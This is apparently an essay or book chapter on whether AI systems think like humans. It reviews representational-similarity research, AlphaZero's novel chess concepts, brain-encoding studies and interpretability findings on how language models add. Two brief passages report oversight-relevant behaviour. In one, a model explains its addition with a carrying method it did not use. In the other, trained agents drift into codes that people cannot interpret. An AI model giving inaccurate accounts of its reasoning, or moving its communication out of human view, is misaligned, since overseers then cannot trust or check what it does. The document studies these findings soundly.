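Minsky's argument works better for what a mind computes than for how it computes it. Two minds could agree about all of arithmetic and still reach their answers by different procedures, as the child and the calculator do. Minsky also expected the scarcity of ideas to matter less for complicated things, which can vary in many ways, and he thought that aliens far ahead of us might have concerns we couldn't understand.

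### Distinctions that nobody has a concept for

*Xeno-Interpretability* also suggests looking for differences in complicated ideas. The paper proposes that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and calls these xeno-representations. In one hypothetical example, the same internal feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected final chord, an exception that changes what a law means, and a late step that changes the result of a program. "Overturning an expectation" roughly describes all four cases, but the model might be tracking something more precise.

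The paper uses a counting argument to show that there is room for such distinctions. It goes as follows.

1. At any moment, a layer of the network is in some state, meaning a particular pattern of activity.
2. A distinction separates the states that have a property from those that don't. Every possible set of states therefore gives a distinction.
3. If activity can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states. Cantor's theorem, a basic result about infinite sets, shows that there are more sets of states than could ever fit in a numbered list.
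4. Every human description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings do fit in a numbered list.
5. There must therefore be distinctions that no finite description picks out.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, *N*, and $2^N$ possible distinctions. We could in principle describe any of these by listing its states, but the list might be impossibly long. For example, ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states, which gives

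$$2^{1024}\approx 1.8\times10^{308}$$

distinctions. There are only about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters made from the 26 letters and a space, so almost none of the distinctions could have a description that short.

But ten light switches allow just as many distinctions, and nobody thinks light switches have alien concepts. Ten nerve cells allow the same number, if we count each as either firing or silent, so the argument gives no reason to think machines differ from people.

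A distinction is a representation only if the network uses it. A single unit that switches on when the weighted sum of its ten binary inputs passes a threshold can, across all possible weights, divide the 1,024 input states in fewer than $10^{24}$ of the roughly $10^{308}$ possible ways. A large enough network could make any of these distinctions, but training has to find the right weights. Training favours distinctions that reduce the network's errors, and many of a language model's errors are in predicting what people write.

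The argument is also based on counting descriptions, while the proposal is about concepts. "The weighted total of these ten units is above 3.2" is short and exact, but we could read it without knowing what the units represent. One of the paper's examples is a feature that makes widely separated words more likely to share a letter. This is odd to track, but anyone can understand it, so it hardly fits the paper's definition.

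*Xeno-Interpretability* accepts that counting doesn't show which distinctions trained models use, and expects training on human text to produce a large overlap with human concepts. Researchers have mostly found familiar distinctions, such as sentiment, location and truth. The paper suggests this is because they look for familiar ones. A common method is to collect sentences that people have labelled true or false, then train a small program to predict the label from the model's internal activity. This method can't find a distinction that nobody has thought to label.

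That may be the explanation, or models may contain few xeno-representations. To find out, researchers would have to start from the model. They could look for a pattern that recurs across many inputs, change it, check that the model's output changes in a specific way, and only then try to say what the pattern means. If nobody could interpret the pattern, it would still be hard to know whether no human concept could fit or whether nobody had yet thought of the right one, as was once the case with prime numbers.

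### What AlphaZero taught the grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because AlphaZero learned it without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations AlphaZero developed during training. Copying from human games can't explain these correspondences, and they are good evidence for the shared-problem argument. But McGrath and colleagues were looking for concepts that people already had.

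In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to look for concepts that people didn't have.

1. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. One late layer had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, so AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something extra.
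2. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation as in the worse ones. In symbols, $v\cdot z^{+}\ge v\cdot z^{-}$, where $z^{+}$ is the activity for the preferred continuation and $z^{-}$ the activity for a worse one. They favoured directions that involved few units, and treated each one as a candidate concept.
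3. They used example positions to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and tested it on new examples. Selecting for concepts that were teachable in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

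They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
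| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

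The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If they calculated the error across concepts, it is too small. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these results would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The improvement is probably still real, but it is less certain than they suggest.

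It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the particular concepts, or just learned to look for the strange moves that AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers mention the second possibility, but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons about a concept with lessons from random positions. A similar comparison would have helped with the grandmasters, but none of them studied random positions.

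Still, the study is the best evidence here that a machine can develop useful concepts that experts lack. The concepts the grandmasters learned were not xeno-representations in the strict sense, because people could begin to grasp them from a few examples. The five concepts that produced no improvement might be better candidates. But only one grandmaster studied each concept, and attempted only about four puzzles before and four after, so we can't tell whether those concepts were alien or the puzzles were hard.

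The two AlphaZero studies fit Minsky's expectations fairly well. The program rediscovered many human ideas and differed from people in complicated positions, where there is more room for alternatives. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn which ideas belong in which positions and then rarely consider others, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely and gives less weight to how many pieces it has.

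### Which of these minds will anyone build?

Developers choose designs that they can train with the data and computers they have, and that they expect people to use. They don't pick at random from Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, so an artificial mind could be possible in principle and still have no realistic chance of existing. The share of possible minds that are alien is therefore a poor guide to the share of future AI systems that will be.

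Solé and Seoane contrast two views of how far engineers will depart from natural minds. The writer Kevin Kelly predicts "artificial aliens" and thinks the most important thinking machines will be those that "think what we can't think". The other view is that a few design principles limit what can work. Solé and Seoane favour the second view, partly because of convergent evolution. But systems that share a principle can still differ widely. For example, AlphaZero's network consists of ordinary artificial neurons, yet it plays moves that surprise world champions.

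Customers may also prefer machines that seem human. According to Closer to Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge*, the most impressive AI systems used to succeed by being "unhuman". Deep Blue, for example, beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than any person could. The article calls more recent systems "anthropomimetic", meaning they imitate people. This makes human-like behaviour more likely, but a system with a human-like chat persona could still have an unfamiliar internal organisation.

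Some ordinary engineering goals can make artificial minds less like ours. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which agents trained to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents began with human language and drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for success at the task. A company that wanted its agents to exchange information faster might produce the same effect without intending to.

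Such agents might still come to resemble one another. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that increasingly capable networks will converge on a shared representation of reality, but that representation could in principle include distinctions that no person makes.

An unfamiliar mind would therefore probably come from a change in training rather than an exotic design. AlphaZero found new ideas because it had a clear goal, a reliable measure of success and no human games to imitate. Language models begin with human writing, but the more they learn from results and from one another, the more their training will resemble AlphaZero's.

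## Do trained networks represent the world as brains do?

No unit in a trained network corresponds in advance to a particular nerve cell, so researchers can't compare a network and a brain part by part. Instead, they can show both the same items and compare which ones produce similar responses in each. If a network and a monkey's brain both respond similarly to a beagle and a terrier, but very differently to a teapot, they are alike in that respect, regardless of what their individual units and neurons are doing. Li and colleagues used a related idea when they asked language models how similar pairs of years are.

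This kind of likeness is called representational similarity. It bears more directly than behaviour on how a mind is organised, but the scores used to measure it are easy to misread.

### Counting shared neighbours

One simple measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose two networks process the same 1,001 photographs. Each network turns every photograph into a list of numbers, and photographs with similar lists count as close together. For each photograph, we find the ten nearest others in the first network and the ten nearest in the second, and count how many appear in both sets. If the beagle's two sets have three photographs in common, its overlap is 30%. The score for the pair of networks is the average over all the photographs. With *n* items and *k* neighbours each, that is

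$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item *i* in the two networks.

Two networks with nothing in common still score above zero. Each of the beagle's ten neighbours in the second network has a 10 in 1,000 chance of also being among its ten neighbours in the first, so the expected overlap is 1%. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1).

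Other measures are global, meaning they use the similarities between all pairs of items, including the beagle and the teapot. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1. The two kinds of measure can give different results, just as two hand-drawn maps can show the same villages next to each other but different distances from coast to coast.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

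In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph of a beagle on a lawn and the sentence "a beagle on a lawn" are both shadows of the same scene, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should develop similar representations.

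*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarises why this might happen. Each extra task a network has to do rules out some of the representations it could use. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly. This is a version of the shared-problem argument, so it should apply to brains too.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 captioned pictures. They gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, then compared how the two kinds of network arranged the same items. The better a language model was at language, the more closely its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision networks' arrangement of the pictures.

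### Why large networks look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of this trend comes from how similarity is measured. Larger networks usually have more layers and more units in each layer, and both raise the similarity scores even if the networks have nothing in common.

Width matters for global measures because they combine comparisons between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. Take two unrelated networks with *d* units each, all varying by the same standard amount. Over *n* items, any two units will appear slightly related by luck, and the square of their covariance averages 1/(*n* − 1). There are *d*² such pairs, so the total, which is called the cross-covariance energy, averages

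$$\frac{d^2}{n-1}$$

With 1,001 items, it rises from 10 to 1,000 as the width goes from 100 to 1,000. CKA divides out only some of this growth. For random activity, it still gives about 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.5 at 1,000. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake a score of 0.5 for evidence of a shared model of reality.

Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

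Both kinds of measure can overstate how similar deep networks are. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. With more comparisons, the best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

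### What survived the shuffling test

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They kept the pictures in order but reassigned the captions at random, so that the beagle might get the teapot's caption. This destroys any real relationship between the two networks' arrangements but leaves their width and depth as they were. They repeated the whole analysis many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the real score *s* is above the threshold, the corrected score is

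$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

and otherwise it is zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlations for other global measures fell by a similar amount. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were more similar to the vision networks in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place those items.

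Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They named it after Plato's student, who wrote about the relations between things. It is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that matched on every distance would also match on neighbours, but it is a much weaker claim about how alike two minds are. Two systems could both place beagles next to terriers and still differ on whether dogs as a group are closer to wolves or to furniture.

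### Can both views be right?

Shi, Han and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) by ranking the measures from strict to lenient. If all the distances between items match in two networks, then the order of those distances and each item's nearest neighbours must match too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Studies that use different measures can therefore reach different conclusions about the same networks without any of them being wrong.

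The same measure can give different results depending on how many items are compared. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues also found that, with ten neighbours, the typical overlap fell from 9.1% on 256 images to 0.85% on 16,384.

The comparison became much harder, though. The ten nearest of 256 images might simply be the other dogs, but the ten nearest of 16,384 might be other brown dogs lying on grass. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed fairly steady. With ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance also falls as the set grows, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the measured overlap rose relative to chance, from about twice that level to about 14 times. The similarity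 between vision and language models is real but mostly coarse. If the matches in the larger set were spread evenly, fewer than one image in ten would have even one neighbour in common.

Shi and colleagues also questioned whether the shuffling test had ruled out global convergence. They measured how CKA changes with language model size in four model families. In this table, 1 means similarity always rises with size and −1 means it always falls.

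| Language models | Raw best-layer score | After the shuffling correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction removes or reverses the trend in three families but hardly affects it in the fourth. Shi and colleagues think this happens because the threshold depends on whichever layers have the highest chance score, and these may not be the layers that match best. When they chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

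I think this is right, but their results should also make us cautious about the convergence that seemed to survive. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the networks' activity before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. A trend that reverses when we treat a few extreme values differently is weak evidence about the structure of reality. The comparison also included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three scores will rise with model size one time in six by chance.

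Shi and colleagues have a mathematical explanation of how two networks could share neighbours but not distances. In a simplified model of learning, they prove that two networks trained towards different goals will, with enough data, put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. If $D_A$ is the squared distance between two items in the first network, the second network's squared distance is

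$$D_B=2\left(1-e^{-D_A/(2t)}\right)$$

where *t* is a training setting. With *t* = 1, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7. The order is the same, but the largest distance is now only about twice the smallest.

Stretching of this kind could make two minds that know the same things look different, though this doesn't seem to be what happens in practice. When Shi and colleagues trained ordinary image networks towards the two goals, the networks in all 64 pairs differed even in which images were neighbours. In existing vision and language models, stretching explained almost none of the difference between their distances.

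### Easy pictures and hard ones

An average over a thousand pictures also doesn't show which ones the networks represent similarly. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the representations of many networks to line them up as closely as possible, then scored each picture by how similarly the networks represented it. Typical, uncluttered pictures scored highest. The networks differed most on odd or crowded scenes, which people also tend to find ambiguous.

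After the rotation, Saha and colleagues took a picture's representation in one vision network and looked for the nearest one in another. They found the same picture 64% to 87% of the time among 5,000 pictures, where guessing would succeed once in 5,000 attempts. All the networks had learned to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen, so they had more in common than a vision network and a language model do. The pattern also fits Minsky's expectation that minds will share simple ideas and differ in complicated ones.

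### Similar to each other, but about what?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that even a perfect match wouldn't show what the networks represent. Suppose a network usually enters a certain state when it sees a dog, but also enters it when it sees a horse in bad light. If the state represents dogs, the network has made a mistake about the horse, but if it represents anything that looks roughly like a dog, the network has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Finding the same pattern of activity in a second network doesn't solve it, because we can ask what the state represents there too.

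On one view, whether a network's internal state represents something depends partly on how the rest of the system uses that state. If later parts of a robot's network use a state to decide when to throw a stick, that is some reason to think the state represents dogs. A similarity score doesn't measure this use. Two networks can arrange pictures in the same way because they have both recovered the structure of the world, or because they have both found the same useful shortcut in photographs. This objection is stronger against the claim that networks capture reality than against the claim that they are alike, since two minds that share a shortcut are still alike.

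### What 162 vision models share with monkeys and people

To compare a network with a brain, researchers usually record how a neuron or a small region of the brain responds to many pictures, fit a formula that predicts the response from a weighted sum of the network's activity, and test the formula on new pictures. The formula may have thousands of adjustable weights, so it can extract a little useful information from a network that is mostly organised differently from the brain. A good prediction shows that the network contains the information, but not that the information is arranged as it is in the brain.

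In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether the features that networks share are also the ones that matter to animals. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of objects and broke down each model's arrangement of the pictures into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for food and another for red things. They then scored each dimension by how reliably it reappeared in the other models.

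The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while two runs of the breakdown on the same model would typically agree at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from universal. People who looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension couldn't interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Most of the shared dimensions were about meaning, such as whether something is an animal. The dimensions people couldn't interpret mattered just as much to how the models arranged the pictures. They may be quirks of individual models, or some may be distinctions that people have no concept for.

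Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps recognise objects (a correlation of 0.74 across models). They also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

These figures mean that models that had more in common with other models tended to be better at the predictions, not that the models matched monkeys or people 74% or 76% of the way. The predictions were only modestly accurate. Using the more widely shared half of its dimensions, a typical model picked the same odd one out as a person 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

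The results support the idea that networks and primates converge on some of the same features, but not that this happens because the networks become more capable. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy was reliably related to how widely shared its dimensions were. Training data and tasks did seem to matter in some cases. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. Mahner and colleagues point out that most of their models were built for tasks that people find useful, and that the pictures showed everyday objects.

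### Better at naming objects, worse at predicting neurons

For some years, vision networks became better models of the brain as they became more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this trend has reversed. Networks predicted the responses of monkey neurons better as their accuracy rose to about 70% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the objects in photographs. At that accuracy they explained about half of the variation in the responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

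The reversal also appeared when hundreds of networks were tested against a second set of recordings. Of these networks, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues found a likely reason by asking people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. They compared these marks with the parts that most affected each network's answer. Up to a point, more accurate networks relied more on the parts people had marked. Beyond that point, they increasingly used other clues, such as background textures and watermarks.

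This counts against the simplest version of the shared-problem argument, on which networks should become more like us as they get better at the problem. But a defender can reply that naming objects in internet photographs isn't the problem that a monkey's brain evolved to solve. For example, a network can guess what a photograph shows with the help of a watermark, which wouldn't help a monkey find fruit.

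The networks could also learn to see more as we do. When Linsley and colleagues trained them to name objects and to rely on the parts of the images that people had marked, the networks predicted the activity of monkey neurons better. Their material and basic design therefore didn't prevent them from resembling brains. They had diverged from human vision because nothing in their training rewarded them for using the same clues as people.

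How closely a network resembles neurons can also differ from how closely it resembles human behaviour. An earlier paper on the same reversal, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), notes that larger networks had become more human-like in some tests of perception while becoming less so in others.

### Language models and brain scans

Language models may similarly "outgrow the human language network", to quote the title of a 2025 paper by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues. The language network is a set of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond to both spoken and written language. Researchers usually study it with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow every second or two and so gives a slow, blurry record of neural activity.

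Early evidence suggested that language models become more similar to the brain as they get larger. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models with brain scans and found greater similarity in larger models and in those trained on more text. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that, on the whole, they support the Platonic hypothesis.

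Some of the studies in their review suggest otherwise. One compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and found that, with width accounted for, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues later found a similar effect when comparing networks with each other. Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

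Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that making language models larger soon stops improving their predictions of brain activity. They tested how well models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights could predict brain scans of nine people listening to stories. In one family of models, those with 3 billion and 14 billion weights did equally well, and both did clearly better than a model with 1.5 billion. Storing the weights less precisely usually made little difference to the predictions, although it made the models worse at tests of grammar and of how sentences fit together.

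A 14-billion-weight model is better at language than a 3-billion-weight one, but it predicts the scans no better. It may have gained abilities that the brain's language network doesn't have. But the experiment also limited the larger model's advantages, because the models were given at most about 20 words at a time, while the listeners could remember the whole story. With nine listeners and a blurry signal, the scans may also be too crude to reveal a finer likeness. The levelling off is therefore good evidence that a modest model captures most of what we can currently predict, but much weaker evidence that larger models are no more like us.

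### Training the likeness away

Most of these studies only show that models and brains have something in common. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove this overlap to find out whether it affects how the models work. They used three fairly small language models and brain scans of people reading stories, including a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

1. They attached a small predictor to the language model, which learned to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's internal states.
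2. They adjusted the language model in the opposite direction, so that its states became less useful to the predictor. At the same time, they kept training it to predict the words of the story.
3. As a control, they did the same to another copy of the model but shuffled the brain scans, so that the scans no longer matched the words.
4. They tested both copies on more than 200 tasks involving grammar, meaning and reasoning.

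The copies predicted text about equally well, but the one that had lost its similarity to the brain did worse on the tasks overall. In a further experiment, models trained to become more similar to the brain outperformed the control, but not always the original model.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that language models need this similarity to be good at language. Their experiment improves on correlational studies because they changed the model and observed the effect. But the averaged differences for grammar, meaning and the other areas were not statistically significant when taken separately, and the method didn't work consistently on GPT-2.

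A simpler explanation is that the model gets worse at language because training removes information about grammar and meaning. Brain activity during reading depends on both, so training has to remove this information to stop the model from predicting that activity. Similarly, if we trained a weather model to hide everything that predicts how many people carry umbrellas, its forecasts would get worse, but that wouldn't show that it had represented umbrellas. The experiment shows that models use some of the same information as brains, but not that they have to organise it in the same way.

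Another experiment used a language model to change brain activity instead. According to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used the model to find sentences that would strongly increase or reduce activity in people's language network, and the sentences had those effects. This result is harder to dismiss as an accident of curve-fitting, because the model's predictions had to hold for sentences chosen for their extreme effects. It is still compatible with a view the same paper attributes to Antonello and Huth, that models and brains pick up similar features of language but don't process it for the same purpose.

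### Different worlds, different representations

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer an explanation of why the likeness is real but partial. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism or system can sense, act on and care about. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but it can't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which depends on senses, body, goals and energy supply for an organism, and on design, training data and objective for a network. On this view, two systems' representations will be alike only where these constraints overlap.

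On this view, vision networks resemble human brains because people took the training photographs, chose the categories and loosely based the networks' layers on the visual system. People also wrote the captions, which could explain why language models and vision networks represent the same things as similar, even if neither has learned the structure of reality.

Since both hypotheses predict a good deal of likeness between today's networks and brains, we have to look at cases where they disagree:

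| | Universal convergence | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why do two capable systems differ? | At least one has noise or errors that it could still get rid of | Each may suit its own senses, data and goals |
| What happens as both get more data and capacity? | The differences shrink | Many differences remain |
| What if a large network learned only from bat echoes? | It would come to resemble networks that learned from photographs | It would resemble a bat's brain more than a person's |

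Bosch and colleagues emphasize the first row most. They point out that differences between species are systematic and useful. Some moths have neurons that help them steer by the stars, and mantis shrimp have 16 types of light-sensing cell where we have three. Networks also differ systematically from people, for example by relying more on texture and less on shape.

This is less persuasive about networks than about animals, because a regular difference can still be a mistake. A network that relies on texture may sometimes call a cat with elephant's skin an elephant, and a better network might not rely on texture in this way, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

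The second row is a better test, but the evidence is mixed. Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate vision networks were becoming less like primates, and Mahner and colleagues found no link between accuracy and shared dimensions. Both findings fit the Umwelt hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues found that neighbour overlap grew with ability, which fits universal convergence better, although that trend can depend on how researchers treat extreme values.

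The Umwelt hypothesis has a weakness too, because it can explain almost any result after the fact. Whether two systems turn out to be alike or different, a proponent can infer that the systems' constraints were too. Bosch and colleagues even allow for overlap "on a deeper structural level", to cover cases such as the separate evolution of light-sensing organs in different animals. They also accept that some features may be universal, since echoes, sight and touch can all reveal a solid obstacle. To make the hypothesis testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which constraints matter and how much likeness each should produce.

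The third row suggests how to do that. Researchers could record bat-style echoes and take photographs at the same thousands of places, then train one series of networks on the echoes and another on the photographs, without human labels. As the networks grew, the researchers would measure how many of each place's nearest neighbours were the same in both kinds of network. They would always count the same proportion of places as neighbours and subtract the overlap found when the pairs were shuffled. If the overlap kept rising towards that between two photograph networks, that would be strong evidence for universal convergence. If it levelled off far below, even for places whose echoes contained enough information to tell them apart, then a machine's similarity to us would depend on how much data about our world its developers gave it.

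## Does learning from human writing make a machine think like a human?

Most of what a language model learns about the world comes from text people wrote. According to the training-data argument, this is enough to pass on human patterns of thought, even to a system with no body and no evolutionary history. People produce text by thinking, so a network may have to reproduce some of that thinking to predict the text accurately.

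*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives two examples of what predicting text can require. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs to be able to multiply. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. An Anthropic model with no training beyond text prediction ended this story with David giving Linda a lukewarm reference.

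A network might pass a test of whether it can follow a character's false belief by relying on similar stories it has read. To rule that out, researchers have written new stories. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tests of this kind. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. On another new set of tests, it scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. Memorised stories can't easily explain those results, so GPT-4 had probably learned something general about beliefs.

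### Brains as prediction machines

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives a broader reason to expect machines to think like humans. In *Ourselves*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that prediction underlies intelligence at every scale. Bacteria have to predict events to survive, and single neurons seem to learn to predict sequences. Recognising a banana is also a kind of prediction, because you expect it to still be a banana when you turn it round. If he is right, a network that learns to predict text is doing what brains do, though it predicts different things.

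Neuroscientists often object that artificial networks are too unlike brains for this comparison. Agüera y Arcas answers some of their points and concedes others:

| Difference | His response |
|---|---|
| Nerve cells send brief pulses and are far more complicated than artificial units | A larger network of simple units can in principle approximate a network of complicated ones |
| Back-propagation is biologically implausible | Researchers have devised more plausible versions, and there is some evidence of such learning rules in brains |
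| Specially altered images fool vision networks | A 2022 study found that they fool the primate visual system too |
| Vision networks may have hundreds of layers, but the brain has only a few | He concedes this |
| Signals in many vision networks travel one way, but feedback dominates the cortex | He concedes this too |

His answer about complicated neurons is weaker than it looks. The theorem behind it guarantees that the simple network can give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs, but not that it produces them in the same way. A calculator and a child, for example, can get the same sum by different methods.

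Agüera y Arcas points out that a network with 100 layers can be rewritten as a looped network that runs for 100 steps. He admits that this is close to a trick of notation, and that a deer that needed 100 steps to see a tiger would be too slow to escape. But a looped network can act on a rough guess after a few steps and refine it later, as we do when we look twice. He thinks the important difference is that the cortex remembers what it has just seen and keeps updating its predictions.

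Language models have a kind of loop, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. We can only find out whether that makes their processing similar to ours by studying their internal workings.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million units, called features, which often represent something recognisable, such as "ends in 9". They then traced which features affected which others, and checked their explanations by changing features in the original model and observing the effect on its output.

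The model added 36 and 59 in two ways at once. Some features dealt only with rough size, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. Other features dealt only with the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The method works because the rough estimate can be off by up to four without changing the answer. It also never involves carrying a 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced this longer conversation too and found the same features active as before.

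Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. Its training text contained many sums, and the model could learn any internal procedure that predicted the answers. The text also contained people's explanations of how they add, and the model learned to produce similar explanations without learning to add that way.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in text with no plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model used the feature to predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Few people would calculate the date of a reference like this, but doing so improves the predictions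 of a network trained to predict every token.

Other models use even stranger procedures. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by manipulating it. A dial marked from 0 to 9 shows how turning can add. Moving forward nine marks from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B also uses circular representations of numbers, and that it uses the same addition module to help work out which month comes six months after August.

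These findings clearly show a model producing human-like output by an unfamiliar procedure, but they don't show that models always work this way. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and they chose to present successes. The contrast with people is also weaker than it seems, because we too memorise the sums of single digits and sometimes misreport our own reasoning. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and then said they had chosen their pair for its quality.

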